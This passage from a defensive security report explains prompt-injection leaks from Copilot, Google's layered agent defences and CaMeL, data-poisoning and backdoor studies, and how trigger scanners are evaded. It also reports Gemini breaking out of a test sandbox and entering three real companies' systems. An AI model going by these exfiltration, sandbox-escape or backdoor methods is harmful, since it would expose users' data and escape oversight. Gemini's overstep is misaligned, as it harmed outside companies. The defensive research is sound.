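| ReLeak, December 2026 | Email | Image request through Bing |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Email | Links in documents that Copilot created |
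| ReLeak, December 2026 | Email | Code running in Copilot's sandbox |

The security firm Varonis found SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the page briefly displayed an attacker's image while the reply was still arriving. The image request went to Bing, which the browser was allowed to contact, and Bing then sent a request to the attacker's address. In August 2026, Varonis' *CoSnitch* described another one-click leak in the consumer version of Copilot.

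ReLeak is closer to EchoLeak, and the same research team found it. The team now works for Cato Networks, a security vendor that bought Aim in September 2025, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, and found three separate attack routes that needed no click. Microsoft's injection classifier failed to stop the attacks. The Cato team knew of no affected customers.

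One route used Bing to fetch an image, as SearchLeak had. Public accounts do not establish whether both attacks used the same Bing feature, but the repetition suggests that Microsoft's search for variants was incomplete. In the document route, Copilot saved a file with a link that contained private data, and a Microsoft background service later visited the link. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the visit could happen after the conversation had ended.

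The third route ran code in a sandbox that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocked outgoing traffic, but the researchers got a request out. BeyondTrust had found a similar gap between advertised and actual isolation in Amazon's sandbox. Both providers had named the right control, but testing showed that it did not fully work.

Microsoft was faster this time. The Cato team reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November, taking roughly four to 16 weeks for each. But the underlying weakness remained. Outside text still shared a prompt with private data, the model could still follow instructions in that text, and trusted Microsoft services could still carry the data out. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

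The number of disclosures does not by itself show that Copilot has become less secure, since more people may be looking for flaws and AI makes them easier to find. Microsoft has also published brief advisories about other Copilot leaks. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one flaw from October 2025 with a score of 9.3. It was also a form of command injection, but the description is too short to show whether outside content and private files were combined in the same way.

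### What customers could do

Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Customers could not inspect the classifier or change the list of approved image sources. They would also have had trouble noticing an attack, because the browser's request went to a Microsoft address and might not have looked unusual to a company monitoring its own network. Microsoft knew about this serious flaw for about five months, during which its customers could not see or fix it.

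Because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, it could fix the flaw there for every customer, including companies with no security staff. By contrast, the July 2026 flaw in Amazon's AgentCore toolkit remained until each developer installed an update. Central control can also spread a mistake widely. The label fault, for example, affected customers whose own settings were correct.

Customers can still limit how much data an attack could take. Copilot can retrieve only what the user has permission to open, but People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* warns that outdated sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups often give employees more access than anyone intended. If a company had removed an employee's unneeded access to payroll files, an EchoLeak attack through that employee's Copilot could not have taken those files, though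 the company could not have stopped the attack itself.

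## How Google defends its agents against prompt injection

Google's assistant, Gemini, faces the same problem as Copilot because it reads a user's email, documents and web pages and can act on what it finds. In May 2025, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) proposed three principles and a defence that combines fixed rules with the judgement of AI models. The three agent controls that Google added to SAIF five months later follow the same principles.

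### Three principles

The first principle is that every agent needs *well-defined human controllers*. The system must distinguish their instructions from everything else the agent reads, and must ask them before the agent does anything critical or irreversible, such as deleting a lot of data, making a large payment or changing security settings. This requirement covers fewer actions than SAIF's later rule, which applies to any action that changes the user's data, so it should interrupt people less often.

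Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not reliably separate instructions from data, so it cannot meet this principle by itself. The software around it has to track who wrote what.

The second principle, *limited powers*, is least privilege adjusted to each task, as in SAIF. For example, a general-purpose agent would lose the ability to delete files while it helps with creative writing. The system should determine what kind of task the user has asked for before the agent reads any outside text. Otherwise, a planted instruction could influence which permissions the agent gets.

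The third principle is that an agent's actions, and its planning where feasible, should be *observable*. Besides the logging that SAIF also recommends, developers should label each tool as read-only or able to change something, so that automatic rules can use the label. Chris Betz, Google Cloud's chief information security officer, goes further in *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security* (Zorz, 2026), an interview in which his main concern is being able to trace, audit and reverse every agent action. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot take back an email, so actions that cannot be reversed need stronger checks beforehand.

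### Why Google combines rules and models

Google's first layer of defence is a *policy engine*, ordinary software that intercepts each of the agent's actions and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In one of Google's examples, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. Another rule stops an agent from emailing outsiders just after it has processed data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves. Amazon also puts its main limits outside the agent.

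Díaz and colleagues give two reasons why such rules are not enough. Agents can take too many kinds of action for anyone to easily write rules covering them all. Rules also lack context. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be sending the summary its user asked for or stealing the document, and a simple rule cannot distinguish between the two.

The second layer uses AI models to make these judgements. Developers train the main model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Guardrail classifiers look for planted instructions, and other models can estimate whether a proposed plan is likely to end badly. These defences can catch attacks that no rule covers, but attackers can fool them, and their mistakes are hard to predict. Google considers them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

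There are strong reasons to combine the two layers, but the combination protects some actions much better than others. The rules block a $600 purchase even if an attacker has completely deceived the model. But they allow an email to an approved supplier, so only the model-based layer can stop the agent from attaching the wrong file. A company should therefore list the harmful actions that its rules permit, because it depends on a model's judgement to prevent them.

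### The layers in Gemini today

In 2025, Google's *mitigating prompt injection attacks* listed five defences in Gemini besides model training: classifiers, security reminders to the model, removal of suspicious links and formatting, requests for confirmation, and notices to users. Google has since added more defences because Gemini can now browse websites, run code and work across a user's files. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes the current set using the example of a user who asks why an electricity bill was $389.

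| Layer | What it does | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Compute Engine | Runs the browser and any code in an isolated virtual machine | Fixed isolation |
| Injection classifiers | Scan web pages, emails and files before the planning model reads them | Models |
| Checks within the model | Help Gemini treat outside text as information, not instructions | The model |
| Outbound link rules | Restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send data to | Fixed rules |
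| Policy Guardian | Inspects commands, scripts and file changes before they run | Fixed rules for routine cases, a model for unclear ones |
| Action Safety Agent | Compares each consequential action with the user's request and the steps so far | Apparently a model |
| User takeover | Hands the browser to the user at a sign-in page | The user |

If a fake promotional email contained instructions for Gemini to send the user's details to an outside link, the classifiers might detect it. If the classifiers missed the email and Gemini followed the instructions, the link rules could still block the address. These rules cover the kind of route that EchoLeak used to get data out of Copilot.

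The Action Safety Agent can ask for confirmation even if the user has told Gemini to "always allow" a tool. This should help people who have stopped reading approval requests. But if a model decides which actions are serious enough to need approval, an attacker can try to make a harmful action look routine. The $500 limit in the 2025 paper does not have this weakness.

Before launch, Google's testers hid instructions in shared documents, emails and web pages and tried to make Gemini leak data or skip confirmations. Google says it turned their findings into automatic tests. Google does not report how often each layer failed, so customers cannot tell how much of the protection comes from the fixed rules and how much depends on the models.

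### Testing with attackers who adapt

Google's AI research lab, Google DeepMind (2025), explained how it tests and trains the Gemini model itself. In the basic scenario, Gemini can read and send email, and an attacker sends the user a message with planted instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini passes private information to the attacker.

The lab automated the attacks. In some methods, a language model writes a planted instruction and uses Gemini's response to improve it. Other methods test many small variations of the text and keep the most promising.

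Several defences worked well against a fixed set of attacks but became much less effective when the attacks could adapt to them. These included Spotlighting, which marks outside text and is also used by Microsoft, and asking the model to check its own work. The lab then trained Gemini on successful attacks, teaching it to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's request. The lab reports that this significantly lowered the attacks' success rate with little effect on ordinary tasks, but that no model is completely immune.

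Someone who attacks by email can adapt the attack without seeing how the victim's assistant responds. The attacker can open an account with the same assistant, practise on it until an email works, and then send the victim only that email. A fixed test leaves out this practice. It also becomes less informative once developers have trained a model on similar attacks.

A Cisco study shows how much the testing method can matter. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the researchers attacked 15 models from five companies, first with single prompts and then in conversations where they could rephrase a refused request. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better in conversations than with single prompts, and its conversation rate of about 8% was the lowest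 of all the models. A buyer who had seen only the single-prompt scores would have ranked the models wrongly. These were direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the model, so the percentages do not apply to instructions hidden in an email.

Most of the planted instructions now on the public web are crude. @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026) reports on a survey by Google's threat intelligence team, which searched an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Many of the instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated. However, the number of malicious instructions grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more skilful. The survey also covered little social media and no email. A fixed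 test may therefore be a fair guide to the attacks an agent meets while browsing, but a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do to a particular company.

### The 2026 figures

The newest published results for Gemini come from an indirect prompt injection benchmark by the AI security company Gray Swan. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that 0.7% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon and none against its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon.

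These are very good results, but how good depends on how many attempts the attacker had. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a comparison that used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The chance of success against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% over 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 20.0% over 15 attempts. Help Net Security does not specify the number of attempts behind Argon's 0.7%. If the figure is for a single attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts (1 − 0.993¹⁵ ≈ 0.10). The true chance could well be lower, because attempts against the same model tend to fail together. For Opus 5, the same calculation predicts 3.0%, which is higher than the reported 2.0%.

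Carbon's result of zero successful attacks is also somewhat uncertain. If Carbon faced the same 1,130 attacks, a model that failed against about one such attack in 400 would still have roughly a 5% chance of getting the same result.

Few customers can use Carbon yet, because Google is releasing it first to selected security professionals. Google's safety report on Argon is 217 pages long, but thezvi, reviewing it in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains of scores given with no indication of what they mean. According to the report's summary of its prompt injection results, Argon resisted attacks "in most test scenarios". thezvi nevertheless calls its resistance world class. That may be true, but a company can't use "most" to decide whether an agent should read strangers' email and send payments.

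### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system that limits what a deceived model can do, whereas better training makes a model harder to deceive. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the system with an example from the DeepMind paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes.

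1. **Plan.** A *privileged* model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it to the address. Nothing in the notes can change this plan, because the privileged model never sees them.
2. **Run the plan.** An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, carries out the program line by line and makes all the calls to tools.
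3. **Read the untrusted text.** When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter passes them to a second, *quarantined* model. This model has no tools. It can only return the value that the program asked for, such as an email address.
4. **Label the data.** The interpreter tags every value, much as Microsoft's FIDES labels data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Bob's address therefore carries the tags of the notes.
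5. **Check the action.** Before the interpreter sends the email, it compares the tags with a policy. The policy might allow the email if the recipient is already trusted, and otherwise block it or ask the user.

The first three steps come from a design Willison proposed in 2023. The DeepMind researchers found a flaw in it. An attacker who can edit the notes could replace Bob's address with their own, and the quarantined model might return it. The plan would be unchanged, but the document would go to the attacker. The tags and the policy deal with this, because the interpreter can detect that the address came from an untrusted file.

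CaMeL also catches some data leaks that a sandbox would miss. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, a deceived agent can still send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow one email and refuse another based on where the contents and the address came from.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

The DeepMind researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agent tasks in banking, travel, office software and Slack. According to Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Successful attacks fell to zero for most models and types of task.

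Some of this drawback comes from planning before reading. If a user asks an agent to open a file and do what it says, the agent can't plan the steps without knowing what is in the file. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a model that, with policies switched off, handled such a request by writing a program that read instructions from the file and matched each one to a tool. This let whoever wrote the file control the agent, which separating planning from reading should prevent.

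The same reruns show how much CaMeL's results depend on its policies. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the agent used a model called MiMo-v2.5. With them, every attack failed, but the number of completed tasks collapsed, a far larger drop than in the original results. *The LLMbda Calculus* also presents a competing system, so its comparison is not neutral, but it is a good reason for a company to measure this loss on its own model and tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), however, describes the loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

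CaMeL is slower too. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

An attacker can also plant false facts instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks on AgentDojo with three versions of CaMeL.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
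| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with ordinary policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

Ordinary policies added very little here. The strict version also tracks *implicit flows*, in which untrusted data affects whether something happens without becoming part of it. For example, an agent might plan to pay an invoice if the supplier's email confirms delivery. The amount and account number come from the company's own records, so they are tagged as trusted, but a false email can still trigger the payment. Strict tracking marks the whole payment as influenced by the email, so a policy can stop it.

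As with FIDES, the company then has to decide which actions it will let outside text influence. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real workplaces than for a benchmark. The DeepMind researchers do not consider prompt injection solved, partly because someone has to write and maintain the policies and users may tire of approving actions.

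CaMeL comes closer than anything else Google has published to meeting the first principle in Google's agent paper, because it keeps the controlling user's instructions separate from all other text. But Google's account of Gemini's current defences does not mention CaMeL, so customers can't assume that Gemini has its guarantees just because Google developed both.

### The $10,000 refund

Google published a smaller design in August 2026 that developers can run and attack themselves. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes the design, an open-source customer-service agent for a shop. The agent reads a customer's return request, writes a short Python script to calculate any deduction, records the refund in a database and sends a confirmation.

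In the demonstration, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000. The customer also tells it to run code that reveals its *environment variables*, settings that often include passwords and access keys. Google puts three controls outside the model to prevent this, rather than relying on instructions in the prompt.

**The gateway** checks messages going to the model and actions coming out of it. It may block a message that contains the wording of a known jailbreak before it reaches the model. This check is deterministic, but a customer can get around it by rewording the attack. The check on actions is much stronger. If a customer's message leads the model to attempt a $10,000 refund, the gateway compares the amount with the limit and blocks the refund. As with Amazon's discount rule, this works only if the value of the order does not come from the model.

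**The code sandbox** runs the agent's scripts away from the machine that holds the keys. It has no network connection, limits memory and processing, and ends any script after five seconds. A malicious script cannot read the host's settings or send anything to an outside server. But the agent receives the script's result and might repeat it to the customer, so developers must also keep secrets out of the sandbox.

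**Signed database writes** make tampering with refund records detectable. The agent signs each entry with a cryptographic key, and the database verifies the signature before accepting it. If someone later gets into the database and changes a $149 refund to $10,000, the signature no longer matches, and a background audit raises an alert. The signature does not prevent the change, so the shop could still lose money if it pays refunds before the audit runs.

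All three controls work on the attack that Google chose, but a more patient attacker would ask for less. If 200 customers, each with a $149 order, persuaded the agent that they had returned goods they kept, the shop would lose $29,800, almost three times what the first customer asked for.

| Control | $10,000 refund on a $149 order | 200 undeserved refunds of $149 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Refuses, because the amount is over the limit | Allows each one, because none is over the limit |
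| Code sandbox | Contains the malicious script | Runs 200 harmless calculations |
| Signed writes | Would expose a later change to the amount | Accepts 200 genuine signatures |

A signature proves which agent made an entry but doesn't show that the agent was right to make it. To stop these refunds, the shop needs a rule that checks whether the customer deserves one. The gateway could require a warehouse record that the goods have arrived, which a customer cannot create by talking to the agent. The shop could also cap the daily total at $1,000, so that the agent could make only six of these refunds, worth $894, before a person had to look at them. A low cap would delay refunds to honest customers on busy days, so the shop would have to weigh those delays against the possible loss.

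The demonstration also does not test how well the signing key is protected. For real deployments, Google recommends keeping the key inside special hardware, where nobody can copy it. The demonstration runs on a developer's own computer and simulates this key service with an HMAC key, a shared secret that can both create and check signatures, so anyone who steals it can forge entries. A successful test therefore shows only that the database rejects bad signatures. Even the hardware would not help if an attacker took over an agent with permission to use the key, because the hardware would sign whatever the agent sent.

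Google advises developers to write automated tests for the gateway's rules and rerun them whenever they change the prompt or the model. A shop that adopts the design should add the 200 small refunds to those tests.

### When Gemini left its test environment

Google's designs rely on isolation, which failed during a test of Gemini in May 2026. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in what should have been a closed environment. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that a fault gave the model internet access and that it got into three real companies' systems. Gemini was carrying out its assigned exercise on the wrong targets, not following instructions someone had planted.

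Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model thought the sites were part of the test and stopped in all three cases. TechRadar writes that Gemini stopped because it had worked out that the systems were outside the test, while SC Media's *Gemini hacked three companies* says only that it stopped once it was in. Stopping because the systems were outside the test would be a sign of good judgement, but stopping once it was in might just mean that it had finished the task. In either case, the companies were relying on the model's behaviour, because the barrier that should have kept it away from them was missing.

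Google said it learned of the incidents from Irregular in late July, and confirmed them publicly in September. ynet's *גוגל* reports that Google had not announced them earlier because they had caused no harm, but that it had told the affected companies. Irregular described them as the same issue it had already reported to several AI companies. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also entered real systems during Irregular's tests.

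The delay matters as much as the fault. A closed environment should produce no outside traffic, so even one connection to the internet shows that something is wrong. Either nobody was watching for such connections, or the warning did not reach Google for about two months. Since logs are of little use if nobody acts on them, the delay is also a failure of Google's third principle.

When Google launched Argon, it named sandbox hardening as one of four areas where safeguards had to improve before a wider release, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Customers can check their own sandboxes with little effort. Before an agent starts work, a tester can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, by every route the agent could use, and confirm that each attempt fails and sets off an alert. Testing one route is not enough, because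 BeyondTrust found that Amazon's sandbox blocked ordinary connections but let domain name lookups through. The tester should repeat the check after every change to the network.

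## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning may change a model before any customer rents it, whereas sandboxes and permissions limit an agent while it runs. The main worry is a *backdoor*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, the *trigger*, appears in its input, and then it does something the attacker chose.

Google names five controls against data poisoning: sanitising training data, keeping an inventory of models and data, restricting access to them, checking their integrity, and using development tools that are secure by default. Grzelak and colleagues add *provenance*, meaning tamper-evident records of each dataset's source and contents. Under SAIF, the model's creator is responsible for all of this.

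### Cheap ways into public datasets

Much training data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two cheap ways to exploit this. One takes advantage of the fact that many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which users download the images themselves. When the domain behind an address expires, anyone can buy it and put different images there. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets.

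Their other method relied on the predictable order in which Wikipedia's snapshots copy articles. A vandal could edit an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a moderator reversed it minutes later.

Both problems have fairly simple remedies. Maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each image so that users can detect a swap. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or give moderators time to review an edit before including it. But a hash shows only that content has not changed since the maintainer first collected it, so it doesn't protect users from content that was already malicious.

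### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

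The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each standard run used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. Including repeats and some runs with different amounts of clean data, the team trained 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

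The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured the *perplexity* (improbability) of the text it wrote next. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled writing. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. These models still wrote normally without the trigger.

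The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents therefore made up about 0.00016% of its training data.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
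| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data falls more than twentyfold from the top of the table to the bottom, but the attack works about equally well. Collecting more clean data therefore does little to protect against it.

The result has important limits. Gibberish is only a nuisance, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also did not give their poisoned models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting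 any documents into the training data, rather than writing enough of them.

### What the controls can stop

If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 25,000 still gets 250 into the training set. The filter would have to remove more than 99.6% to leave fewer than 100, the number at which the attack failed in the experiment.

Existing filters do not seem very effective against poisoned data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined comment sections as a way to poison training data. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages, to avoid harming real sites, and processed the pages with the tools used to build an openly documented training dataset.

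1. About 3.4% of the pages had comments.
2. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
3. Of those pages, 5.5% passed the filters for language, quality and obvious junk.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, so an attacker trying pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to place 250 documents. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if every site accepted the comment (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300). Other developers' filters may be stricter. These filters are designed to detect poor writing, not attacks, and they removed natural comments about as often as planted ones.

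A filter built to find poison can do better. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for datasets of images and text that caught at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 test datasets, though it also discarded up to 16.2% of the clean examples. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

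Provenance shows where a document came from, not whether it is harmless. A Wikipedia snapshot has a well-documented origin but may still contain a malicious edit made a minute before it was taken. Provenance is more useful for deciding how much to trust a source. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots to find recently added text. These measures need records of who wrote each part of a page, which a record for the whole dataset doesn't provide.

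Provenance also helps a developer trace affected models after an attack, especially when combined with what Google calls *lineage*, a record of the datasets, the changes made to them and the resulting models. An inventory serves a similar purpose, but none of these records shows which data is poisoned.

Access control stops insiders and thieves with stolen credentials from altering stored data, but it doesn't stop the developer's own crawler from collecting a poisoned public comment. Integrity checks have the same gap because they protect whatever the developer stored, and a signature on the finished model file cannot reveal a backdoor learned in training. Secure tools address a different weakness. Grzelak and colleagues warn that companies' home-made tools for sorting and labelling data often lack robust security.

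### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor was meant to make an AI agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer.

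One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". A user at a targeted company could easily set off such a trigger by accident, so the attacker would not need to plant anything else. With this trigger, the agent using the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. The agent never issued the command on a test set of ordinary requests, and it scored about as well as a clean model on capability tests, so a customer trying it out would have noticed nothing.

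The most effective documents were ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software update, that presented the command as the normal one to run at that path. They did not imitate a conversation with an agent, so filters for suspicious chat transcripts would miss them.

However, this attack took far more material than the gibberish attack. A share of 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would need to post more than 12 million comments. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate fell to 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The figure of 250 should therefore not be applied to every backdoor.

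The two 2026 studies also found opposite effects of model size on whether poisoning survives later training. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another and found that larger models retained less of it. At 1.3 billion parameters, the poison shifted the model's preferences by 19 percentage points before tuning but only 2.6 afterwards. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that ordinary chat training affects general opinions but doesn't include the backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't correct the response to it.

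Hu and colleagues consider controls on the agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data. A sandbox without network access would block the download whether the command came from poisoned training data or a malicious email.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A developer can also search the model itself for backdoors. Microsoft (2026) describes a scanner based on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts the model with markers from its chat format, collects the output fragments and tests which ones behave like triggers. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random.

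Microsoft reports that the scanner worked on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and is less reliable for open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. It also needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send requests to a rented model cannot use it.

Another group tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional series. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 short samples from the model was related to the backdoor. The researchers sampled without a prompt and did not run the whole scanner, so the result applies to only one step of the method, tested on a trigger with no fixed wording.

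*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test with about 800 backdoored models. One method tried some 24,000 candidate strings and ranked them by how often each set off the unwanted behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. An auditor could try every token in a model's vocabulary but not every possible phrase. Methods that had to construct the trigger never recovered it, and no method reliably found every backdoor.

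Attackers can also adapt to a known scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that identified part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker kept the backdoor training out of the layers it scans and then made other changes to those layers. In eight of those cases, the other changes were random noise, which did not weaken the backdoor. A clean scan, like a passed prompt injection test, is therefore better evidence against known attacks than against new ones.

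### Data that customers add when tuning

A company that tunes a rented model takes on the creator's responsibility for the data it adds. Souly and colleagues found that during tuning, too, the success of poisoning depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. They tuned a model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

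Poisoned tuning data can also expose other people's records. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) considers a company that tunes a model on conversations contributed by its users. An attacker submits normal questions and answers, along with examples in which someone asks for "a question about" a topic and gets one of those questions back. The model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including other users' questions.

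When 50 poisoned examples were added to about 5,000 clean ones, the attacker could recover 8.8% of other users' questions almost word for word from one model, up from 2.4% without them. The best filter missed most of the poisoned examples, scoring 0.378 on a scale where 1 means finding every one with no false alarms. Each example looks like a harmless maths exercise, so a human reviewer might miss them too.

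Tracking provenance is more useful at this scale. If the company records which account contributed each example, it can limit how many it accepts from each account and remove all of an attacker's examples at once, although an attacker could open several accounts. The company can also leave customers' conversations out of tuning, or follow AWS's advice and let only people cleared to see the tuning data use the model. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights but must be able to query the finished model.

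### Search indexes and agent memory

Most companies that rent a model connect it to a search index of their own documents rather than training it, and an attacker can poison that index. Google's definition of data poisoning covers only data used in training or retraining, so a team relying on that definition could conclude that poisoning is entirely the provider's responsibility.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack called PoisonedRAG. The attacker plants a passage that resembles an expected question closely enough for the search to find it and that also supplies the attacker's answer. For example, someone with editing rights to a company's internal site could add a page headed "Which bank account do we use to pay this supplier?" that gives a false account number. The assistant may then repeat that number to the finance department. Because the page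 contains no instructions, a classifier that looks for prompt injection may not flag it.

Checking the wording is a weak defence because the attacker chooses the wording. *RAGSentinel* (2026) makes this point about documents that are fluent, relevant and plausible. Access control is much more effective here than for public training data, because the company decides who can write to the index. The company could accept bank details only from the finance system, and leave email from strangers out of the index unless a task requires it. Provenance helps if the assistant shows who wrote a page and when, so that an employee can question an account number that a contractor added yesterday.

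A poisoned index is also easier to repair than a poisoned model, because deleting the page removes the source without retraining. But an agent with a memory may have saved the false account number and could use it in later sessions. The survey treats planted memories as the same kind of attack as planted documents. If the agent records the source of each memory, the company can delete the ones that came from the bad page.

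A tester can check this without special tools. The tester uses an account with few privileges to add a page with a false budget for an invented project, asks the assistant for the budget, and then deletes the page. If the assistant still gives the figure in a new session, the false information remains in its memory or in an old copy of the index.

### What a renter can ask the provider

Grzelak and colleagues say Google's continuous scans for known flaws include its data and training systems. They also recommend tracking how far the organisation trusts each dataset and limiting access to essential staff. They give no figures for how completely Google does this or how much poison its filters catch. Microsoft's scanner examines finished models. AWS's tuning advice covers the data customers supply, and its advice to verify the integrity of model files concerns tampering after training.

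A customer can put the same questions to all three:

- Does the provider treat comments and other anonymous text differently from the rest of the web?
- When it plants harmless test documents at the start of its data pipeline, how many reach the training set?
- Who has searched the finished model for backdoors, with access to the weights, and did they test against attackers who knew the method?
- Does the provider train on customers' conversations or ratings, and can one customer's contributions affect another's model?
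- If it found a poisoned source tomorrow, how long would it take to identify the affected models and tell customers?

The question about test documents is probably the most informative, because the answer is a measured rate. Graf and colleagues had to estimate that rate from outside, but a provider could measure it on its own pipeline. The provider could publish the result without revealing its filters, though the test should include documents written to get past them.

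## Malicious models and default permissions in Google's Vertex AI

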